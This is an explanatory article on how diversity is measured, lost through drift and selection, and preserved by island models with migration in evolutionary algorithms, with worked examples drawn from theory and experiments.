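# Maintaining diversity in populations of evolved or trained AI systems

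## What does diversity mean in a population of AI systems, and why does it shrink?

A population of AI systems is a set of candidates from which a program, or a group of people, keeps some, copies them and alters the copies. The oldest and most closely studied case is the evolutionary algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. It holds many candidate solutions to a problem, drops the poor ones and replaces them with altered copies of the better ones. Diversity is how much the members of a population differ from one another. It tends to fall as the process runs, and researchers have written extensively about how fast it falls and how to maintain it.

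Engineers first cared about diversity because a uniform population searches badly. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) explains that similar members explore only one region of the possible solutions, that mixing two near-identical parents achieves little more than a small random change would, and that a population gathered in one place copes poorly when the problem changes. Uniformity also affects safety, because a fault in one member is probably present in nearly all the others.

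A member of the population can be almost anything that a computer can copy and alter. Theorists mostly study bit strings, which are rows of zeros and ones, because they can prove theorems about them. Programs are another common choice, and a language model can now alter them. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini rewrite short assembly programs that fight one another inside a simulated computer. The designer doesn't even have to build in the copying. *Computational Life* (2024) reports that self-copying programs arise from random ones, mostly because the programs run together and rewrite one another. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) got the same result in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, starting from 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each.

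Neural networks that train side by side form a population when the training procedure replaces the weights (the numbers a network learns) of bad networks with those of good ones. Language models form a population in a looser sense. Developers train variants of one base model and build further on those that do well, so many models belong to one lineage. Developers and users, rather than an algorithm, select which models to keep.

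One generation of an evolutionary algorithm has three parts. Variation makes new candidates by mutation, which randomly changes one parent, or crossover, which mixes two. Scoring gives each candidate a number, called its fitness. Selection uses fitness to determine which members stay in the population and which are copied.

The (μ+1) evolutionary algorithm, where μ is the population size, is a simple version that makes the order of the steps easy to follow. At each step, it picks one string of n bits at random, copies it, and flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, so that one bit changes on average. It then scores the copy and uses it to replace the worst string in the population if the copy scores at least as well. Many practical algorithms instead replace the whole population at once. They draw N parents with a bias toward high scores, and the N children become the next generation.

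### Genotype and phenotype

The genotype is what the process copies and alters, such as a bit string, the text of a program or the weights of a network. The phenotype is what the system does, meaning its outputs, behaviour or score. Selection acts on phenotypes, while copying and mutation act on genotypes.

Many genotypes can share one phenotype. If a four-bit string's score is its number of ones, 1100 and 0011 differ in every position but both score two, as do four other strings. With strings of 100 bits, about 10^29 different genotypes score exactly 50. Neural networks have the same property because reordering the hidden units of a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. A layer of ten units therefore has more than 3.6 million equivalent arrangements of weights.

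Researchers have to choose what counts as a program's phenotype. Kumar and colleagues studied programs called warriors, which compete in Core War, a 1984 programming game in which the last program still running wins. In each round, their procedure evolves a new warrior against the winners of earlier rounds. They defined a warrior's phenotype as the list of its scores against 317 human-written warriors, none of which it had faced during its evolution. They defined its genotype as a text embedding of its source code, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the text.

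Across 96 independent runs, each with a different starting warrior, the winners' phenotypes (how they behave) became more similar over the rounds, while their genotypes (their code) stayed about as varied.

The effect is weak. It appears only in the statistics of many runs, and the fitted curve implies that full convergence would take exponentially many rounds. The genotype measure is also questionable, because a text embedding may reflect a program's wording as well as its logic. The embedding does carry some information about behaviour, since a simple linear model using it alone explained 46% of the variance in how many human-written warriors a program could beat or tie. Still, varied source texts are poor evidence of varied behaviour, and anyone who reports that a population is diverse has to say at which level.

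### Measuring diversity

Measuring diversity means choosing a formula as well as a level. For example, a population might contain six strings: 1100, 1100, 1010, 0011, 0111 and 1110. If each string's score is again its number of ones, the first four score two and the last two score three.

The simplest measure is the number of distinct types, which ecologists call richness. The population has five genotypes and two phenotypes. Richness ignores how evenly the members are spread over the types, so 995 copies of one string plus five other strings, each different, would count as six types.

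Entropy takes into account how members are spread across types. Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues (2003), in *Diversity in Multipopulation Genetic Programming*, define it as H = −Σ F_j log F_j, where F_j is the fraction of members that belong to type j. They apply it to genotypes, where identical programs form one type, and to phenotypes, where programs with equal scores form one type. In the six-string population, one genotype has a fraction of 1/3 and four have 1/6 each. With logarithms to base 2, this gives H = (1/3)(1.585) + 4(1/6)(2.585), or 2.25 bits. Six different strings would give 2.58 bits, and six identical ones would give zero. The phenotypes have fractions of 2/3 and 1/3, which give 0.92 bits.

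A related index is the chance that two members drawn at random, with replacement, belong to different types. Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty (2022), in *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits*, write it as D = 1 − Σ F_j², where F_j is the share of the population belonging to type j. For the six genotypes, D is 1 − 8/36, or 0.78. Geneticists often call this quantity H, but here H always means entropy.

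All of these measures treat two strings as either the same or different. Mean pairwise distance also measures how different they are. For bit strings, the usual distance is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ. Lengler, Opris and Sudholt (2023), in *Analysing Equilibrium States for Population Diversity*, point out a quick way to sum it over all pairs. If c members out of N have a one at some position, then c(N − c) pairs differ there. In the example, each of the four positions has either four ones or two, so each contributes 4 × 2 = 8. The total is 32, and dividing by the 15 pairs gives a mean distance of 2.13.

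| Measure, for the six strings | Genotypes | Phenotypes |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct types | 5 | 2 |
| Entropy | 2.25 bits | 0.92 bits |
| Chance that two random members differ (D) | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Mean pairwise distance | 2.13 positions | 0.53 points |

Mean distance has its own weakness, since tight clusters can score very well on it if they are far apart. Three copies of 0000 and three of 1111 have a mean distance of 2.4, higher than the example's, although they contain only two types and one bit of entropy.

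When a population consists of groups, its diversity splits into a part within the groups and a part between them. For example, suppose one group contains 1100, 1100 and 1110, and another contains 1010, 0011 and 0111. The chance that two random members, drawn with replacement, differ is 4/9 in the first group and 6/9 in the second, which averages 5/9. In the whole population it is 7/9. The difference of 2/9 is the diversity between groups, about 29% of the total. In the extreme case, the members of each group are identical but the groups differ from each other, so all the diversity lies between groups. This is the case to watch for when a population is divided into separate islands.

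The last measure is based on ancestry. Hernandez, Lalejini and Dolson (2021), in *What can phylogenetic metrics tell us about useful diversity in evolutionary algorithms?*, counted the steps on the family tree between each pair of living types and averaged them. This average can be higher in a population with fewer types. Five phenotypes that all branched off a recent common ancestor have a mean distance of two steps, whereas two phenotypes from old, separate branches may be six steps apart.

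Hernandez and colleagues tested five selection methods on five problems and found no reliable correlation between diversity of ancestry and number of phenotypes. In some cases the correlation was negative. However, on an artificial problem built to reward exploration, diversity of ancestry predicted later success better than the number of phenotypes did, at least for the three selection methods meant to keep a population diverse. On the other four problems, both were much weaker predictors. So ancestry alone does not show whether two systems behave alike.

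### Loss by chance

Diversity falls even when every member scores the same. Suppose N parents produce N children, and each child copies a parent picked at random. By luck, some parents leave two or three copies and others leave none. Out of 100 parents, about 37 leave no copy, and if one of those was the last carrier of its type, that type disappears. Population geneticists call this loss genetic drift and study it in the Wright–Fisher model, which is the process described here.

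The rate follows from one observation. Two children can differ only if they copied different parents, which has probability 1 − 1/N, and if those parents differed. So each generation multiplies the expected value of D by the same factor:

D_t = D_0 (1 − 1/N)^t

*Understanding crop genetic diversity under modern plant breeding* gives the version for plants and animals, which uses 2N because they carry two copies of each gene, whereas programs and networks carry one. For N = 100 the factor is 0.99, and since 0.99^69 is almost exactly one half, chance alone removes half the diversity in about 69 generations. For N = 1,000 it takes about 693. The formula gives an average over many populations, and diversity in any single population changes much less smoothly.

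In *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025) measured how long chance in selection takes to make a population uniform. They gave every string the same score, switched off mutation and crossover, and ran a genetic algorithm until all its members were identical. With random strings of 100 bits and the common "roulette wheel" method, in which each draw is independent, populations of 100, 200 and 400 became uniform after an average of 205, 394 and 818 generations. This is about twice the population size in each case, so a larger population delays uniformity but does not prevent it.

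The result depends on how the algorithm draws its parents. Gulayeva and colleagues also tried stochastic universal sampling, which spaces its draws evenly, so members with equal scores get exactly one copy each. None of those populations had become uniform by 100,000 generations, when the runs were stopped. Drift comes from uneven draws, which a designer can partly control.

The number of members in a population can be a misleading guide to how fast it loses diversity. Geneticists use the effective population size, which is the size of a Wright–Fisher population that would drift at the same rate. For a population of constant size N, Deffner and colleagues give it as (N − 1)/σ², where σ² is the variance in the number of copies that members leave. In the Wright–Fisher model, σ² is about one. If a few favoured members supply most of the copies and σ² rises to three, a population of 100 drifts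 like one of 33 and loses half its diversity in about 23 generations instead of 69.

A past drop in population also lowers effective size. In an example by Deffner and colleagues, a population of 1,000 fell to ten members for a time ten generations ago and then recovered, but its effective size is only about 92.

### Loss by selection

Selection removes diversity much faster, and by design. Selection pressure is how strongly a procedure favours better-scoring members over the rest. Researchers usually measure it by takeover time, the number of generations until copies of the best member fill the population when selection acts alone. A shorter takeover time means higher pressure.

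*A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (Goldberg and Deb, 1991) gives the standard calculation. It assumes a well-mixed population, in which any member can compete with any other. Selection is by tournament. Each tournament draws s members at random and copies the best of them into the next generation, and tournaments repeat until that generation is full.

Let Q be the fraction of members that are not copies of the best. A tournament produces such a member only if all s entrants are of that kind, so Q turns into Q^s after one generation and into Q raised to the power s^t after t generations. Start with one best member out of N, stop when all but one are copies of it, and solve for t:

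t* = (ln N + ln ln N) / ln s

In a binary tournament s is 2. With N = 400 the sum in brackets is 5.99 + 1.79 = 7.78, and dividing by ln 2 = 0.693 gives 11.2 generations. The growth is easy to miss at first, because the number of copies starts at one and roughly doubles each generation, reaching about 31, or 8% of the population, after five. The share is 47% after eight generations, 72% after nine, 92% after ten and 99% after eleven. Takeover is faster in larger tournaments, taking 5.6 generations with four entrants and 2.8 with sixteen.

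Drift, by comparison, took about 818 generations to make a population of 400 uniform. Binary tournaments, which are among the milder selection methods in common use, do it about seventy times faster.

The formula describes the expected course, but chance can change the outcome at the start, when there is only one copy of the best member. If tournaments draw their entrants independently, the best of 400 members has about a 13.5% chance of entering none of the 400 tournaments in the first generation and being lost. The second best then takes over instead, and the population ends up just as uniform.

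Weak selection doesn't preserve diversity either. Fitness-proportional selection copies members in proportion to their raw scores. If the scores start out evenly spread between zero and one, the takeover time that Goldberg and Deb derive is about N ln N − 1, or roughly 2,400 generations for 400 members. Takeover is this slow because the poor members disappear first, leaving survivors whose scores are so close together that the best has hardly any advantage. But drift would very likely have made the population uniform long before then, with chance determining which member remained. Gulayeva and colleagues note more generally that at low selection pressure, drift can make a population uniform almost regardless of fitness.

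The rule for removing members matters as much as the rule for copying them. Sudholt describes the selection pressure of the (μ+1) algorithm as quite low because it picks parents without regard to score. But the algorithm also removes the worst member at each step, and this creates pressure of its own. Goldberg and Deb analysed Genitor, which uses the same removal rule, and found that even with no bias in the choice of parents, the best member multiplies by a factor of e, about 2.7, over N steps, where N is the population size. The factor for a binary tournament is two. By their formula, an algorithm like this fills a population of 400 with copies of the best member in the equivalent of six generations. *Anisotropic selection in cellular genetic algorithms* (2008) notes that selection pressure is weaker when the members are arranged on a grid.

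A program can take over a population without a score deciding which programs are copied. In experiments by Cicala and colleagues, a program spread if running it happened to copy its bytes over a neighbour's, and the initially random population grew visibly more uniform as such programs spread. Passing a mathematical test made a program more likely to run but did not copy it.

The first copiers to dominate needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for other code, so the population could solve fewer mathematical tasks as they spread. Later, a more compact copier that needed only a few bytes displaced them, and task-solving code returned in the freed space. The compact copier also withstood mutation better, so it still took over, though more slowly, when the experimenters removed the reward for solving tasks. A population fills with whatever gets copied most reliably, and usefulness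 helps only to the extent that the rules tie it to copying.

### What mutation puts back

Mutation keeps making new variants, so a real population need not end up perfectly uniform. Lengler and colleagues worked out where the balance lies for the (μ+1) algorithm when all strings score the same. Each step removes a small fraction of the existing diversity through drift and adds a roughly fixed amount through mutation, and the two cancel at one particular level. For N strings of n bits and an average of m flipped bits per mutation, the mean distance between two random members at that level is

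(N − 1)mn / (2(N − 1)m + n)

Ten strings of 1,000 bits, with one bit flipped per mutation, settle at a mean distance of about 9, whereas random strings of that length differ in about 500 positions. The ten strings stay close together as they move through the space of possible strings, even though nothing restricts them. With 1,000 strings, the mean distance settles at 333. Surprisingly little else affects this distance. Any mutation method that treats all positions and both bit values alike gives the same result for the same m, and many common forms of crossover leave it unchanged.

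These numbers apply when there is no selection. Lengler and colleagues suspect that these numbers are upper limits for most natural problems, because selection favours members that share whatever trait scores well. They have not proved this, and they expect counterexamples to exist.

Mutation can also maintain more diversity than the ten strings suggest. *Achieving Tight O(4^k) Runtime Bounds on Jump_k* (2024) studies a population confined to strings with exactly k zeros, all of equal fitness. Two such strings can differ in at most 2k positions. When k is small, that maximum is low, and with suitable settings mutation brings the average distance close to it.

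Mutation mostly restores variety close to the existing members, which doesn't help if the better solution lies far away. This is why theorists single out premature convergence as a kind of failure. Every search is supposed to converge eventually, ideally on a good answer. In premature convergence, as Sudholt defines it, a population collapses into copies of one genotype, or a set of very similar ones, before it has properly explored the space of solutions.

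His standard illustration is a problem called TwoMax. A string's score is the number of ones or the number of zeros in its n bits, whichever is larger, so there are two perfect answers, all ones and all zeros, which differ in every bit. A random starting population has some members with more ones and some with more zeros. Suppose the (μ+1) algorithm reaches all zeros first. Any exact copy of that string can then replace a lower-scoring member. Unless the population is large compared with the length of the strings, the copies fill it before any of the members with more ones reaches all ones.

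From then on, only a single mutation that flips every bit can reach the other answer. The probability of that is n^(−n), or about one in 2 × 10^44 for strings of just 30 bits.

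## What changes when a population is split into islands?

A population that has settled on one answer to TwoMax is stuck there, but a second population, started separately, may settle on the other. The two answers mirror each other, so a single run is equally likely to end on either. If each of four separate populations ends on one of them, the chance that both answers are found is 1 − 2(1/2)^4, or 87.5%. With ten populations, it is 99.8%. The island model builds on this by splitting one population into subpopulations, or islands, which evolve separately and occasionally exchange a few members.

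Each island loses diversity faster than the undivided population would, because it is smaller. If 400 members are split evenly over ten islands, drift halves the diversity within each island of 40 in about 27 generations, compared with 277 for the undivided population. Binary tournaments fill an island with copies of its best member in about seven generations instead of eleven.

However, different islands can lose different variants. Without mutation, migration between islands or differences in members' scores, each island eventually becomes uniform, but about 90% of the original diversity (the chance that two random members differ) survives as differences between islands. A single population of 400 would eventually lose all of its diversity under the same conditions.

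### Origins

The idea of splitting a population into islands comes from population genetics. In *Evolution in Mendelian Populations* (1931), Sewall Wright argued that a species evolves fastest when it consists of many small, partly isolated local groups. Selection tends to keep one large population at the best nearby combination of genes. In small groups, gene frequencies drift by chance, so some groups reach better combinations, then grow and spread their genes to the rest. Wright restated the mathematics in plain language for a genetics congress in 1932 (Gavrilets, *Navigating the Landscape of Complexity*). His shifting balance theory, as biologists call it, was very influential, but Crow noted in *Sewall Wright* (1994) that it was still controversial. The scheme might help a computer search even if evolution in nature doesn't work this way.

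Computer scientists took up the scheme in the 1980s, partly because it suited parallel computers, where each machine could run its own island and only occasionally had to send a few candidates to another. Several versions appeared in 1987, and they differed in how they chose migrants. Cohoon and colleagues picked them at random, Tanese picked them by score, and Pettey and colleagues sent each island's best members to its neighbours every generation.

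### The algorithm

A typical island algorithm works as follows.

1. Divide N members equally among M islands, so that each island starts with N/M random candidates.
2. Run an ordinary evolutionary algorithm on each island. Members compete and recombine only with others on the same island.
3. After a fixed number of generations, called the migration interval, choose a few migrants on each island, usually the best, and send copies of them to other islands.
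4. On each receiving island, let the migrants replace some of the residents, usually the worst.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until time runs out, then return the best member found on any island.

If the designer keeps only that winner, the variety among the islands has helped the search but is absent from the result.

The designer also decides which islands can exchange members. In a ring, each island sends migrants only to its neighbours, while in a fully connected network each can send them to any other. *An Island-Based Parallel Biased Random-Key Genetic Algorithm* (Del Río Moldes, Díaz Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) compares both arrangements for loading packages into trailers. It uses up to ten islands of 160 candidate loading plans, with one or five migrants every five or fifteen generations. In a ring of ten islands, a good plan needs at least five migrations to reach the farthest island,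 which takes 75 generations at the longer interval, while a single migration can be enough in the fully connected network.

### Four islands and a deceptive problem

*The Island Model Genetic Algorithm* (Whitley, Rana and Heckendorn, 1998) tested whether islands follow separate paths. It used a four-bit problem whose best answer, 1111, scores 30. The runner-up, 0000, scores 28. Strings with a single one score 20 to 26, those with two ones score 8 to 18, and those with three score at most 6. The strings most similar to the best answer therefore score worst. Theorists call such a problem deceptive because partial information leads the search away from the best answer. For example, strings that begin with 0 average 18.5, while those that begin with 1 average 11.5.

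The test was a calculation with four islands in a ring. Each island's starting mix came from its own random sample of 80 strings. The calculation then treated the islands as infinitely large, which removes drift, and left out mutation, so any difference between the islands came from their starting samples. At each migration, copies of an island's top 5% replaced the bottom 5% of another island. The first migration went to the next island in the ring, the second to the island two places away, and so on.

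| Exchange | Where the islands ended |
|---|---|
| Every generation | All four on 1111 |
| Every second generation | One on 1111, three on 0000 |
| Every third generation | All four on 0000 |

A single population that started with equal numbers of every string also ended on 0000.

Migration helped 1111 because it acts as a second round of selection. The algorithm sends copies of the best strings to other islands and keeps the originals. Across the whole population, this doubles the top 5% and removes the bottom 5%, in addition to ordinary selection. With exchange every generation, two islands moved quickly to 1111. The other two started toward 0000, but migrants then drew them to 1111. With exchange every third generation, the extra selection was too weak to change the outcome.

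Islands can also stay on different answers despite the exchange, as a rough calculation shows. On an island that is nearly all 0000, ordinary selection multiplies the share of a rare 1111 by only 30/28, or 1.07, per generation. But 60% of parent pairs in this model undergo crossover, and crossing 1111 with 0000 destroys the 1111. Its share therefore falls to about 43% of its previous value each generation, and a few migrants every second generation cannot build up. Crossover between migrants and residents also keeps producing new strings at a low rate, so the population retains some variety without mutation.

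Less migration preserves diversity only if the islands would reach different answers when left alone. In this case, the islands that communicated least all reached the same answer, which was the inferior one. The intervals of one, two and three generations are specific to this small model, and theorists have since proved results about the best interval for other artificial problems.

In *Migration, Selection Pressure, and Superlinear Speedups*, Cantú-Paz (2001) used two methods to confirm more generally that migration raises selection pressure when the algorithm chooses either the migrants or the residents they replace by fitness. Choosing both at random avoids the extra pressure. Del Río Moldes and colleagues reduce it by removing migrants from their home island, so that migration moves good members without copying them.

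An island algorithm may beat a single population because it selects more strongly, rather than because it is more diverse. To test whether diversity helps, a fair comparison would give the single population equally strong selection.

### Many small tries or one large one

Whitley and colleagues also worked out a rule for when islands should win. It applies to problems that split into independent parts. Suppose one large population has a budget of t evaluations (candidates scored) and solves a given part with probability Y. Now split the population into M islands with t/M evaluations each, so that the total cost is the same, and let X be the chance that any one island solves that part. The chance that at least one island solves it is 1 − (1 − X)^M, so islands have the advantage when

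1 − (1 − X)^M > Y

In their first example, a population of 2,000 has a 10% chance of solving a part, and an island of 200 has a 5% chance. With ten such islands, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40%. Two islands would nearly match the large population with a fifth as many individuals. In the second example, the small island's chance is only 1%, so ten islands reach 9.6%, slightly below the large population's 10%.

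Solving a problem with S parts means solving every part, so both probabilities are raised to the power S, and the ratio between them grows. With ten parts, the islands in the first example have about one chance in 9,200 of solving them all, while the large population has one in ten billion.

The rule overestimates how well islands perform because it leaves out the difficulty of combining parts found on different islands. Migration and crossover have to bring the parts together, and a string that solves one part may carry bad bits for another. As the string spreads, so do those bits, which geneticists call hitchhiking. For this reason, Whitley and colleagues expected the islands in the second example to do considerably worse than the calculated result.

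The rule also covers problems that do not split into parts, if X and Y are the chances of solving the whole problem. In either case, the benefit of splitting the population depends on how much a larger population improves the odds. Ten separate populations are much better than one population ten times the size if the larger one is only twice as likely to succeed, but splitting gains nothing if it is ten times as likely.

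Biologists have found a similar advantage in a model of populations that reproduce by copying, without crossover. *Population subdivision with migration can facilitate evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* (2013) studies improvements that a population can reach only through worse or equally good variants. Over a wide range of conditions, groups linked by migration reached these improvements significantly faster than an undivided population or a single group alone. Under some conditions, the whole divided population reached them as fast as its fastest group.

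### Experiments with finite populations

Whitley and colleagues then ran real genetic algorithms on four problems. The first joined ten copies of the deceptive four-bit problem into a 40-bit string, spacing out the four bits of each copy so that crossover would often separate them. The second, Rastrigin's function, is a sum of ten independent terms, each with many local optima. In the other two, Powell's and Rana's functions, the variables interact, so an algorithm cannot solve for each one separately.

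The first set of experiments used 5,000 members in total and no mutation. The researchers kept them in one population or split them into 5, 10, 50 or 100 islands, with and without migration, and ran each version 30 times. In the versions with migration, each island sent two or five migrants after a number of evaluations equal to five times its size. The second set used a more typical total of 500 members, in one, five or ten populations, and added mutation. All comparisons counted evaluations across all islands, so more islands did not mean more computation.

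| Problem | 5,000 members, migration, no mutation | 500 members, migration and mutation |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deceptive parts | More islands did better | More islands did better |
| Rastrigin | Splitting did not help | Five islands needed fewer evaluations than one population |
| Powell | One population was generally better, though 50 islands appeared to beat it | Five and ten islands both found better solutions |
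| Rana | Islands behaved much like one population | No significant difference |

On the deceptive problem, islands did better than a single large population even without migration. A random member has a 1 in 16 chance of containing the correct answer to a given part, so even an island of 50 has about a 96% chance of starting with at least one copy. The difficulty was keeping these answers, and a larger population was no better at that. Separate islands settled on different mixtures of right and wrong parts, which gave each right answer more chances to survive somewhere.

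Rastrigin's function was different because the best value for each variable was rare. Each of its ten variables takes up ten bits, so a random member has a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing the best value for a given variable. A population of 5,000 has a 99.2% chance of containing at least one copy of that value, but an island of 50 has less than a 5% chance. Without mutation, an island that lacks the value can obtain it only through migration. Good values spread steadily in a single population, and dividing the population hindered their spread.

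Mutation narrowed the gap because it let small islands create pieces they had never had. Without migration, the islands still did worse than one population on every problem except the deceptive one, but with migration they did at least as well on all four. Five islands of 100 solved Rastrigin's function significantly faster than one population of 500, although all three arrangements needed only about 50,000 evaluations.

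The second set of experiments is the better guide to ordinary practice. The first set used no mutation, which made the starting sample unusually important, and its populations were so large that many of the runs with migration were still improving when they reached the limit. But both sets used only one algorithm and four artificial functions, and no version in the first set found the best answer on Powell's or Rana's function.

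### Evolved programs on islands

None of these experiments measured diversity directly. Tomassini and colleagues measured it in genetic programming, where the members of the population are computer programs, usually represented as trees of operations. Their earlier experiments had shown that loosely connected islands saved computing time and found better programs, and they wanted to test the common explanation that diversity was responsible.

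Besides the entropy of phenotypes (scores) and genotypes (identical programs), they used a third version that groups programs by their distance from one fixed reference tree. This version takes structure into account but can put quite different programs in the same group. In the bit-string example used to compare diversity measures, 1100 and 0011 are both two changes away from the reference 0000, so they count as one type. The example's six strings have 0.92 bits of entropy by this measure, compared with 2.25 when only identical strings count as the same.

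Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues found that multiple populations helped to maintain phenotypic diversity on three standard test problems (*A Study of Diversity in Multipopulation Genetic Programming*, 2003). They offered this as one possible reason why islands performed better.

High phenotypic entropy is weak evidence that islands produce programs with usefully different behaviour, because a phenotype here is only a score. Two programs with equal totals count as the same even if they fail on entirely different inputs. And if some islands lag behind others, the spread of scores goes up even if the population has no more kinds of good solution.

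*Diversity analysis in cellular and multipopulation genetic programming* (Folino, Pizzuti, Tomassini, Vanneschi and colleagues, 2003) compares several diversity measures with performance, on islands and on grids where programs interact only with their neighbours. It concludes that diversity does not necessarily go together with good convergence. A population can stay varied because it is exploring several promising solutions, or because it is making little progress on any of them.

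### When separation pays

Splitting a population into islands helps when a problem has several attractive solutions, small populations can reach them, and chance largely decides which one a population reaches. It hurts when success depends on having many members in one population. In an example from *Designing Efficient and Accurate Parallel Genetic Algorithms* (Cantú-Paz, 1999), four islands of 50 members work on a problem with twenty deceptive four-bit parts. As the migration rate rises, the long-run chance of getting a part right increases toward that of a single population of 200, so migration here only recovers what the split lost.

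This is compatible with the success of islands on Whitley and colleagues' deceptive problem, which also consists of four-bit parts. In their experiments a larger population was no better at solving the parts, whereas in Cantú-Paz's model a larger population is more likely to solve them. So knowing that a problem is deceptive is not enough to decide whether to split a population.

A designer can quickly test whether a split is likely to work by first running the small populations without migration. In experiments by Whitley and colleagues, whenever isolated islands did about as well as one large population, islands with migration did as well or better. If the isolated islands do much worse, they are probably too small, and the designer can use fewer, larger islands or exchange members more often. The same test is useful when a language model writes the candidates, since each one may take a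 lot of computation to produce and islands may have very few members.

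## How much migration is too much, and how much is too little?

Population geneticists have a formula for the simplest case, in which every member scores the same and only chance and migration change the population. They describe the result with F_ST, the share of a population's diversity that lies between islands. LibreTexts' *Neutral Diversity and Population Structure* gives it as

F_ST = (H_T − H_S) / H_T

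H_T is the chance that two random members of the whole population differ, and H_S is the same chance for two members of one island. Both are values of the index D. In the earlier example of diversity within and between groups, which used two groups of three strings, H_T = 7/9 and H_S = 5/9, so F_ST is 2/7, or about 29%. F_ST is zero if every island contains the same mix, and one if each island is uniform but the islands differ.

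Drift raises F_ST and migration lowers it. To see where they balance, trace two members of an island of size N back through their ancestors. In each generation there is a chance of 1/N that both copied the same parent, and a chance of about 2m that one of them came from another island, where m is the fraction of the island that migrants replace per generation. F_ST settles at the chance that the shared parent comes first:

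F_ST = (1/N) / (1/N + 2m) = 1 / (1 + 2Nm)

*Covariance of pairwise differences on a multi-species coalescent tree* gives the same relation, rearranged to estimate Nm. Plants and animals carry genes in pairs, which halves the chance of a shared ancestor in any generation, so their formula is 1/(1 + 4Nm), as Whitlock and McCauley (1999) explain in *Indirect measures of gene flow and migration*.

Nm is the number of migrants that each island receives per generation. When it is one, F_ST is 1/3 for programs or networks and 1/5 for organisms with paired genes. These values do not depend on the size of the islands. Drift is weaker on an island of 4,000 than on one of 40, but a single migrant is also a smaller share of the population, and the two effects cancel.

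Most island algorithms exchange members only every few generations, so the average rate can be well below one.

| Average migrants per island | F_ST, single copies | F_ST, paired copies |
|---|---|---|
| One every 50 generations | 96% | 93% |
| One every five generations | 71% | 56% |
| One per generation | 33% | 20% |
| Five per generation | 9% | 5% |

These values assume infinitely many islands. *Intergenic DNA sequences from the human X chromosome* corrects for a finite number of islands, d, by multiplying the migration term by d²/(d − 1)². With one migrant per generation, the corrected value is 29% for ten islands and 11% for two, compared with 33% for infinitely many.

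The islands also take time to reach equilibrium. A formula from Whitlock and McCauley, adapted to individuals with one copy of each gene, implies that islands of 40 with one migrant per generation move halfway from their old F_ST to the new one in about nine generations. Islands of 1,000 with the same number of migrants need about 230 generations, so a short run may end long before they reach equilibrium.

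F_ST measures the share of the remaining diversity that lies between islands, so it can be high even when little diversity is left. Without mutation, even a little migration eventually makes a finite set of islands uniform. Ten islands of 40 individuals that each receive one random migrant per generation lose half of their total diversity about every 390 generations, compared with 277 generations for an undivided population of 400.

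### When fitness decides who migrates

*FST and GST Statistics in the Finite Island Model (1984)* states the formula's assumption that migrants are a random sample of the whole population. If an algorithm instead sends each island's best member, the islands mix much more than you would predict from Nm.

A random migrant to an island of 40 equally fit members has a 1 in 40 chance that its copies will eventually fill the island. If the migrant outscores every resident, its chance under binary tournament selection rises to about 80%, and the takeover usually happens within about seven generations. This is one arrival in the formula, but its effect is close to replacing all 40 residents. If copies of the same winner reach every island, F_ST can fall almost to zero even though migrants are rare.

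Hitchhiking increases the mixing further. *What is reproductive isolation?* points out that when a gene favoured in two populations spreads from one to the other, it carries genes with no effect on fitness along with it. In an algorithm without crossover, it carries the whole genotype.

Selection can also lower the effective rate of migration, in which case the formula overstates mixing. Whitlock and McCauley note that this can happen when migrants from a very distinct group have unfit offspring. Something similar happened in Whitley and colleagues' four-bit problem, where crossover with the residents destroyed most copies of an arriving 1111.

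Using the formula in reverse to infer migration from similarity is also risky. Two islands that separated recently are still similar, and so are two that never exchange members but receive migrants from the same third island.

### A problem that requires migration

The neutral formula describes how different the islands remain from one another, but not whether the differences help a search. Lässig and Sudholt constructed a family of problems on which migration determines whether the search succeeds. Sudholt calls it LOLZ in his survey, after the leading ones and leading zeros that it counts.

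A LOLZ string has b blocks of ℓ bits, scored from left to right. A block's score is the length of the run of equal bits at its start, so 111010 and 000110 both score three. A run of ones can score up to ℓ, but a run of zeros can score at most z. A block adds to the total only if every block before it is all ones.

With four blocks of eight bits and z = 3, a string whose first two blocks are all ones and whose third begins with five zeros scores 8 + 8 + 3 = 19 and is stuck. Another zero doesn't raise the score, and changing only one or two of the three counted zeros lowers it, so the string can escape only if a single mutation flips all three. In the theorem, z grows with the length of the string, so the wait for such a mutation becomes impractically long.

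A search has about an even chance of starting each block with ones, and the choice becomes irreversible as the run gets longer. The chance of choosing correctly for all ten blocks is therefore about 1 in 1,024.

A single population does no better unless it is large relative to the string, because drift moves all its members to the same side. Isolated islands allow more attempts, but each attempt has the same chance of success. With 100 islands, the chance that ten choices all turn out correct on any one island is below 10%, and for twenty choices it is about 1 in 10,000. Lässig and Sudholt proved that both arrangements fail with high probability even after exponentially many generations.

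Islands with migration succeed because they can correct a wrong choice before they face the next one. In the proof, each island holds only one string, so all the diversity lies between islands. Each island mutates a copy of its string and replaces the original if the copy scores at least as well. At each exchange, an island adopts the best string among its own and those arriving from its neighbours.

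The timing of migration is crucial. Lässig and Sudholt set the migration interval so that islands exchange strings about once per block, around its middle. By then, islands that started the block with zeros are stuck a quarter of the way through, while those that started with ones are about halfway. The islands with ones therefore score higher, and their strings replace those on the stuck islands. If the exchange came too early, an island with zeros might have the longer run by luck and replace an island with ones. If it came only after many blocks, every island might already be stuck.

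The islands must also be well connected, because about half of the successful ones go wrong at each new block and the survivors must at least double at each exchange. The theorem requires any small group of islands to have more than twice as many outside neighbours as members. A ring does not qualify, since ten adjacent islands have only two outside neighbours. With suitable links, the islands almost certainly find the best string within O(n²) generations, where n is the string's length.

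### How isolation restores independence

Migration in this scheme copies the whole string, including blocks that do not count yet, so after an exchange many islands hold identical bits in their future blocks. If those bits stayed the same, those islands would all make the same choice at the next block, and one unlucky choice would ruin them all.

Isolation solves this because bits in future blocks don't affect the score, so mutation can change them freely and differently on each island. If two islands start from the same string and each accepts n mutated copies, a given uncounted bit then has about a 51% chance of matching on both, hardly more than the 50% for two random strings. The interval in the theorem is far longer than this takes, so the outcomes on different islands at the next block are nearly independent.

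This works because selection does not act on those bits for a while. On a problem where every bit affects fitness from the start, selection might keep the copied bits in place, and isolation would not have the same effect.

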